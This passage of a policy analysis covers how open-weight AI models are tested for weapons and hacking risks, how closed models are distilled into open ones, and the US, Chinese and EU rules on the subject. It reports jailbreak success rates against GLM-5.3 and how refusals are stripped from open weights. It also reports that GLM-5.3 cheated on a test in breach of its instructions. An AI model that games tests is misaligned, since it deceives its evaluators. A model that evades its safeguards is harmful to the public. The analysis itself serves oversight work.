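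The benchmark covers terrorism in general, including explosives and avoiding detection, much of which would fall outside a weapons-assistance commitment. The result therefore does not mean that a third of the models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. "Uplift" also has a narrower meaning here than in the trials with novices. Tech Against Terrorism had software search the web for each request and graded what the model added to the results. This is a sensible test of whether the answer contains something hard to find, but it doesn't measure whether a person who reads the answer is more likely to succeed.

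Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Tech Against Terrorism judged that nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including for making explosives. Because the results group all these weapons together, it is unclear how many of the nine gave useful information about biological or nuclear weapons, which are far harder to make than explosives.

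In the pilot, Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, and the Chinese model MiniMax came close behind. These results don't support a simple division between open and closed models, or between Western and Chinese ones. The rankings apply to models with their refusals in place, and anyone who downloads Falcon3 can try to remove its refusals.

### How much the results prove

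CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. A fluent answer about a pathogen may be wrong, and only a specialist is likely to notice. The test is therefore good evidence of how readily the model answers questions about dangerous biology, but weak evidence that its answers would help anyone. Hacking tests have less of this problem because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

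Outside tests can still mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. A correct answer obtained by cheating may overstate the model's skill at the intended task, though an attacker would not care whether the model had followed the rules.

Comparisons with closed models depend on which protections the testers left on. When CAISI measured ability, it ran American models without their usual separate filters, so that refusals would not lower their scores. When it measured safeguards, it turned the filters on for the American models and ran the Chinese ones without any, as a person who downloads them might. The safeguard tests match what each kind of user would encounter, but their results are weak evidence of which company trained its model better. CAISI notes that Z.ai's own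 service might have blocked more requests.

Fasano and colleagues made a similar comparison for Anthropic. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work on Claude with its usual protections. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this result. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's figures for it, but the figures for Claude are harder to check because testers have to use Anthropic's service and the company can change the protections at any time.

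The US government also has an interest in Chinese models doing badly. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, a test the Chinese government would be unlikely to choose. Loke and Casper warn that both countries will be tempted to use safety standards against each other.

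A tester with a stake in the result can still produce convincing evidence, especially when a finding goes against its interest. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack with hidden malicious instructions than other open-weight models, and the US government had no obvious reason to flatter Z.ai. Similarly, if a rival wants to find dangerous abilities, searches hard and finds none, that is more reassuring than a clean report from the developer's own government.

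Other states can repeat only part of CAISI's work. ExploitBench is public, but the biology questions and several other tests are not. Private tests have an advantage, since developers can't train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. A state could publish such a test after using it, so that rivals could repeat it, and write a new one for the next model, but publishing detailed weapons questions would be too dangerous.

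### What several states could establish

If several states tested the same model weights, they could establish a minimum level of ability for the model that none of them could easily dispute. A state that found the model gave competent help with a weapon could show other governments' experts how to reproduce the result. Those experts would not need to trust the state's motives, because they could run the same weights themselves.

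Parties to a treaty would first have to agree on testing details that sound trivial. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, CAISI and AISI scored the same model at 24 percent on it. If a treaty had set a ceiling of 22 percent, GLM-5.2 would have passed the first test and failed the second. A workable agreement would have to specify the version of the model file, the software around the model and the number of attempts. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, open for public comment until February 22, 2027, could be a starting point, but China might not accept an American guide.

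Several testers are also less likely than one to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has such an ability and each of three states has a 60 percent chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. If they use the same questions and software, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could be close to 40 percent. States should therefore share a few tests so that they can compare results, and design the rest separately.

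Repeated tests can also check what a developer says about a new release. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Yet the published model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests. The announcement could still be true, because the model might have done even better without the reduction. But a foreign government that heard only the announcement might have expected a much weaker model.

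To answer the objection about derivatives, each state could spend an agreed sum on removing the model's refusals and training it on hazardous material, then share its scores while keeping its data and methods secret. The states would learn what a capable attacker could make from the weights on that date, but not what others might make from them later. A state might also withhold a result, particularly if it revealed a hacking ability that its own intelligence service could use.

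Such tests also wouldn't show whether the developer had tested its model before release, which would have to be checked in the firm's records. They would examine the two countries unequally, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, while the most capable American models are closed. CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ran without their filters, but a Chinese laboratory can't download either American model to do the same. If cooperation covered only open-weight models, Chinese firms would undergo most of the inspections, and Beijing could reasonably ask what it was getting in return.

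## Distillation of closed models into open weights

Inspections that covered only open-weight models would miss the source of any dangerous abilities those models had gained by distillation from closed ones. Even if an American company kept a model on its own servers, guarded the weights and turned away every suspicious customer, some of the model's abilities might reappear in an open-weight model that anyone can download.

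### How a model learns from another's answers

The trainer sends the teacher questions that cover the skill the student should learn, and keeps the useful answers. They can check a mathematical answer against a known solution, or run a program the teacher wrote to see whether it works.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a small project of this kind. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

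During training, a computer adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's wording more probable. If an answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *yₙ*, the computer tries to reduce

−[ln *p*(*y*₁) + ln *p*(*y*₂) + … + ln *p*(*yₙ*)],

where *p*(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1.

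The original distillation technique, which Google researchers published in 2015, trains a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to possible next words. The teacher might give "rose" a probability of 70 percent, "increased" 20 percent and "climbed" 10 percent, and the student learns to match all three numbers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is impossible with closed models because their developers' services don't reveal these probabilities, so the trainer sees only the word "rose".

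Trainers also want the teacher model's reasoning. Many models now write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the developers of closed models usually hide it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses DeepSeek of asking Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

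### What carries over

Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model, but not "steal" one wholesale, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, contrasts this with the theft of a model's weights, which would give the thief all of the model's abilities at once.

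In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes the remaining work. A developer typically uses the teacher's answers, to perhaps a million questions, near the start of the stage that follows pretraining. The developer then spends a long period generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn mainly from its own attempts. The strongest teacher is often not the best one. Researchers have found that a student sometimes learns more from a smaller model's answers, and that a particular teacher's answers can even make a student worse.

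Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak, such as advanced physics, because later training can build on a first set of good examples. The same would presumably apply to a developer whose model had little skill in finding software flaws.

A student model does not necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards. Filters and account monitoring are separate from the teacher model, so training on its answers does not copy them. The teacher's tendency to refuse is in its weights, but the student learns it only if the training examples include refusals, and a trainer looking for useful answers will usually discard those. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. A White House memorandum of April 2026 went further, saying that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately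 strip security protocols", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Both accounts leave out the student model's own safeguards. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, whose developer US agencies accuse of distillation, refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But when a model's weights are open, these refusals are as easy to remove as any others.

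The teacher's refusals limit what it can pass on directly. If Claude declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, that explanation can't enter the student's training data. The campaigns Anthropic describes were aimed mostly at coding, reasoning and using software tools. These skills are directly useful for cyberattacks, but they help with biological weapons only if the student learns the biology elsewhere. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI raised a more direct concern in a memo, which mentioned possible efforts to get around ChatGPT's protections on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers have also begun to study whether training on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers can make another model better at hazardous tasks.

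### The R1 models of January 2025

The six small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek published alongside R1 were an early public demonstration of how much a student model can gain from distillation. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. Its technical report gives their scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils.

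| Model | Weights | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 47.0 percent of the problems. Learning from R1's answers worked much better than learning by trial and error, at least for a model of that size. The scores cover one kind of problem with short, checkable answers, so they don't show that a student model would gain as much in a subject like laboratory biology.

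The training was also small. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training the 32-billion-weight student took about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or roughly 1,070 hours on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In the earlier example of compute accounting, the inspectors' unexplained remainder of 2.18 million chip-hours could include some 2,000 such students.

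R1 was an open-weight model and its licence allowed distillation, so the source of the students' skill was known. R1's own training was more controversial. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune (2025) asked for evidence to support its suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If the suspicion is correct, some of those models' abilities reached Qwen and Llama through R1.

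### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been getting around its access restrictions. OpenAI said that the accounts reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", as quoted by The News, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

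Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators on June 10, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

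The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea of how much a student model could learn. Lambert assumes that each exchange with Moonshot and MiniMax produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column applies his assumption to all four companies.

| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 |
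| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 |

For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the corresponding stage. Lambert concludes that the data DeepSeek collected would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model. Anthropic named DeepSeek first in its announcement even though DeepSeek accounted for less than one percent of the exchanges.

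The US government made its fullest accusation on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the allegations against each, including that Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

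Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the timeline. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those three models came out, so the three could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House had already claimed in July. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 affected K3. The government may have evidence he hasn't seen, but it has not published any that would settle the question.

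### The replies

When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

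Distillation is a standard technique. Google makes its fast Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, and the White House supports what its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, calls "legitimate AI distillation", as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. The United States objects to distillation that breaks the provider's terms and evades its controls.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helps. The same US official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor, though she considers the evidence that distillation occurred strong. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To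 Be* (2026) argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

These independent judgements support the more modest view. Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect directly, because that would require training the same student model with and without the disputed answers.

American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives an example involving distillation: the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the next stage of training. If Kimi K2.5 was itself trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's capabilities may have passed through it to Inkling, an American model with unrelated weights.

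### Evidence from query logs

Providers look for distillation in their records of which accounts sent which prompts. Anthropic describes many accounts sending variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, accounts had identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic linked the campaigns to companies through network addresses and request metadata, which in some cases matched the public profiles of staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

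A single account used for distillation may look ordinary. In the alleged Alibaba campaign, 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which is fewer than a busy programmer might make. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together.

Resellers make it harder to measure how much a laboratory has distilled. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese customers use commercial services that pass their requests through pools of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A provider that attributed all of a network's traffic to one laboratory would overstate that laboratory's distillation. Some requests might also come from a laboratory's engineers using Claude to write ordinary software. Lambert notes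 that Anthropic did not say which of its products the companies had used.

Logs show at most that somebody collected a model's answers, not that anyone trained another model on them or published it. The public also has only the companies' and agencies' descriptions of the logs, and both have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it has long supported. The papers that Reuters found are better public evidence of distillation because the researchers were describing their own work. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers had trained specialised systems on American models' outputs. Those systems may never appear on a public hub.

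### Evidence from the finished model

The student's weights are little help in identifying its teacher. Thakur and Khoury's tests showed that a student trained from fresh weights resembles its teacher no more than an unrelated model does. If the trainer started from Qwen, comparing weights would point to Alibaba, which developed Qwen, rather than to the teacher's developer.

A student model's answers may contain clues to which model it was distilled from. Several Chinese models have told users that they are Claude, and Lambert attributes this to distillation, since a student learns phrases that recur in its teacher's answers. But a model could also learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online, or from a third model trained on Claude's answers. A careful trainer could remove this clue by deleting every example containing the name.

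A provider could plant stronger evidence in its answers. Suppose it chooses 20 questions that each have two equally good answers, and always gives suspicious accounts the first. An unrelated model that picked each answer half the time would match all 20 choices with probability 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A match on all 20 by a student model would be strong evidence of distillation if the provider had deposited a sealed list of the choices beforehand. The method fails if the trainer never asks those questions or has another model reword the answers. The provider would also blame the wrong developer if the student had learned from another student's answers.

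### A clean record in one country and a dangerous model in another

Suppose the firm in A in the four-state example keeps its model closed. Auditors confirm that it screened its customers, blocked dangerous answers and lost no files. A company in B buys ten million of the model's answers through resellers, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. The user in D removes the new model's refusals and gets competent help with an attack on a hospital's computers.

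A could truthfully declare that its firm had followed every rule. D's investigators would trace the user's file to B's release and find no earlier model that it derived from. Inspectors counting chips would have seen nothing unusual, because the teacher model produced its answers in A's data centres, where the work looked like answering ordinary customers' queries.

The origin of the student's skill matters for assigning blame, but B doesn't need to know it to prevent the release of a dangerous model. If B requires its company to remove the model's refusals and test it before publication, the test measures the model's abilities however it acquired them. A duty based on what a released model can do therefore works much better for distilled models than one based on whose weights it was derived from. It also avoids the problem of definition that New York's legislators faced when they first included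 distilled models in their bill and then left them out.

A ban on unauthorised distillation would be a poor substitute for a commitment against weapons assistance. It would protect American companies' investments, but a developer could still produce a dangerous model by distilling with permission. Thinking Machines, for example, did not need secret accounts to learn from Kimi K2.5. The ban could also cover a model that is good at customer service but useless for weapons work, if it was distilled in breach of Anthropic's terms.

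### Who could answer for the student

The developer of the teacher model is the only party that sees the questions in time to refuse them. It can check the identity of bulk customers, look for coordinated accounts and warn other providers. A duty to take such steps is easy to audit, and companies already have a commercial reason to take them. But new accounts soon replace closed ones, and stricter checks will also turn away legitimate customers, as Toner warns. To guarantee that nobody distils its model, the developer would have to end all outside access. A narrower duty would require it to be strictest with weapons-related questions, where a few useful answers might matter more than a million about customer service.

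Any duty concerning release most naturally falls on the student's developer, because it chose to train and publish the model, can test the finished weights, and is the last party able to keep them private. The teacher's developer may be partly responsible if the dangerous skill came from its model, but that does not justify publishing a student that failed its test. This arrangement does not work if the student's developer is in a country that has not joined the commitment, or if it trains the model in one country and publishes it from another.

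Resellers share some responsibility, since their business depends on hiding who their customers are. They are probably the hardest to regulate, because a reseller network can operate from several countries and reopen under another name.

B's government would not automatically be responsible for what a private company did. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. SecureWorld notes that the US advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference, and that the agencies gave no direct evidence for it. Encouragement and awareness fall short of the instructions, direction or control that would make the state responsible for the company's conduct. B would still have to exercise due diligence over releases, and a warning from another government would make it harder for B to claim that it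 could not have known of the risk.

The same reasoning applies to A. A government whose own agencies have publicly described large-scale extraction from its companies' models can't later say that such extraction was unforeseeable. So far, American proposals have concentrated on the foreign developers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a bill approved by a House committee in April would require assessments of extraction campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would provide powers to sanction them. None of these measures would by itself oblige an American company to control access to its model better. Fudan University interprets the campaign against distillation as preparation for controls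 and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms, so Beijing may suspect the motive behind any American proposal on distillation.

Each state could answer for the conduct it can supervise. State A would vouch for its companies' access controls and tell State B when its companies detect a distillation campaign aimed at hazardous subjects. State B would vouch for the tests of every model its companies publish. Before acting on a warning from A, B would want to see some of the query logs, but these contain trade secrets and other customers' questions. An auditor trusted by both states could examine the relevant logs and report only whether they supported the warning.

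Defences against distillation can also interfere with outside testing. The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, though it says safety researchers should be told about such changes. A government laboratory in B that sends thousands of difficult questions to A's closed model looks much like a distiller. If A's firm weakened its answers without telling the laboratory, the laboratory would underestimate the model's abilities. The two states would therefore have to register the laboratory's accounts in advance, and A's firm would have to trust B not to use the answers for training.

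## National support for open-weight developers and commitments on weapons

A government that vouches for its companies' safety tests may also be paying for their models, or relying on them to avoid dependence on another country. The United States, China, the European Union and South Korea all encourage developers to publish weights, and all four have officially acknowledged that AI could help people build weapons. The encouragement and the acknowledgement mostly appear in separate documents, or in separate parts of the same one. These texts rarely specify what should happen if a model that the government wants published turns out to be dangerous.

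### American policy up to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of powerful AI models partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Models counted even if their developers had added safeguards against such use. The order also asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing these models' weights. In July 2024 the department concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risk so that it could act later.

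President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. By July, according to *Beyond the Binary*, the United States had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable rules specific to open-weight models.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed the same month. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the text, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than private companies. In a passage quoted by Semafor, the plan leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It tells the government to create a supportive environment for open models, and it also proposes a financial market for computing power so that small developers could buy it more easily. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* also lists an updated plan for federal research and cooperation with the National Science Foundation.

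Elsewhere, the Action Plan calls for tests of the most powerful models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The passage on open models doesn't mention weapons, and the one on testing doesn't distinguish between models that a company will publish and those it will keep on its servers. A federal tester could therefore examine an open-weight model before release, but the developer would still decide whether to publish it, even if the result was alarming.

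### The review that leaves out open weights

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence to publish or distribute a model.

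The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at helping someone grow a pathogen and never qualify for it. The order doesn't mention open weights. Its timetable suits closed models better, because their developers can give selected partners access first. Developers of open-weight models can create a similar stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but that stage ends permanently when they publish the weights. In its firmest measure against misuse, the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

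Officials turned the order into a more detailed framework and previewed it to large technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the meeting said they were considering adding these models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) also reports that open-weight models might face review after a breakthrough in their abilities.

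One reason for the exemption may be that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. That justification depends on what the framework means by "state-of-the-art". A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) that the framework doesn't clearly define the term. If the term means "as good as today's leaders", an open model that matches last summer's best closed model will stay exempt, even though the closed model was powerful enough for review when it was new. Using a fixed level of hacking ability as the threshold for review would avoid this.

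Exemption also has a commercial cost. Some open-weight developers told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and feared that customers would prefer closed products that appeared to have government approval. Chinese open models, which worry the US government most, also appear to be outside the review.

Secrecy makes the framework less useful to other states. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it, and smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that the government might have good reasons to classify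 the test questions but none to hide how the programme works. A rival government could learn a good deal from published rules on who must be tested, when and by whom, even without seeing the questions.

### The campaign for open weights

Eleven days before the preview, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and France's Mistral, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models beyond its own, since people who run them need chips.

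The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that outsiders find and repair more flaws in open ones. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That argument is strong for cybersecurity, where commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack. It is weaker for biology, because a model that helps defenders understand a new pathogen doesn't give them a vaccine in time.

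The letter doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. It asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on real and demonstrated harms. If only an actual attack counts as a demonstrated harm, protections will come after thousands of people have downloaded the model. The signatories' principle would be compatible with worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss if laboratory results also counted.

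MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to this campaign, which Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led. The campaign originally targeted restrictions on Chinese models proposed in retaliation for distillation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump and two members of his cabinet in the week before the preview, according to Mitchell. The timing suggests that the meetings may have changed the framework, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

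MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models in general would be a mistake, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test because the firm running the test had misconfigured the test. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse Meta from testing version 1.2 as rigorously as 1.1.

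As reported, the framework would let Meta publish version 1.2 without showing it to the government. There seems to be no public record of a federal review, or confirmation that Meta has released the weights. If version 1.2 is out, it ranks below Amazon's Ergo on Raschka's index.

Opponents of MacCarthy's proposal say that a review is pointless if people can remove the safeguards afterwards. He replies that people can also get around safeguards on closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. A more direct answer would be that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model.

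### What the White House Accord covers

Trump and six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers the biological and chemical risks that the June order omitted. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All except Anthropic have published the weights of at least one language model.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety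 Promises* lists the same four layers. Neither account mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, published weights or derivatives.

The controls suit an open-weight model well until its release. Meta, for example, can monitor a model while training it, and an auditor can check whether Meta tested a version with the refusals removed. After publication, the controls cover only the copies on Meta's own servers. It is unclear whether "deployment" includes publishing weights, as it does in California's SB 53.

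A strict reading of the promise to fix problems would still constrain open releases. If a company promises to fix the problems it finds, and knows that it can't fix a published model, it should look for problems before publishing. The six companies could adopt this reading in their internal standards without changing the Accord, or they could decide that the promise ends at publication.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the first deadline is December 31, 2026, by which each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee by then. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that the timetable will cover biosecurity as well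 as cybersecurity. No deadline requires the auditors to finish an audit.

The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text refers only vaguely to possible laws or regulations. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, isn't a signatory, and neither are the smaller American firms that publish weights. The United States could use completed audits to show what six companies did, but those audits would not cover its leading open-weight model.

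### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs found that firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models as an alternative.

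These measures address dependence on a rival, but they would not stop a person from downloading a Chinese model at home and asking it about nerve agents. More American open models could help with verification, because American regulators can question the developers and inspect their records before they release a model. The government would lose that advantage if it exempted the new models from review to help them catch up with China's.

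### China

China promotes open models more systematically. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy that calls for a thriving open-source community. The plan encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work and to count it when assessing staff. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, cover both open and closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, they mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected abilities.

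Chinese guidance is more specific about weapons. A standards committee drew up the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it advises developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. A second version, from September 2025, adds that openly published models can pass their defects on to derivatives and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models.

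The framework treats published weights and weapons as parts of one problem, unlike the American documents of 2025 and 2026. Its advice on training data matches the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't set a score above which a developer must keep a model private.

The main legal change of 2026 was an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, which commits the state in general terms to support AI research and to strengthen risk assessment and safety supervision. Cheung and Wang have since reported signs that Beijing favours tiered governance of open-weight models, which would presumably mean closer scrutiny of the most capable ones. The motive might be to protect strategic national interests rather than safety, a possibility *Beyond the Binary* raised about government restrictions on open releases. Such a restriction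 might keep a dangerous model off the internet, but officials could also lift it for reasons unrelated to danger.

### The European Union and South Korea

European governments support open models partly to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. The EU helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for European languages, and France treats Mistral's open models as a route to technological independence. Mistral's safety work was limited for a company of such national importance. In mid-2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that the company had published a framework for screening users' inputs but no further tests of its models' abilities.

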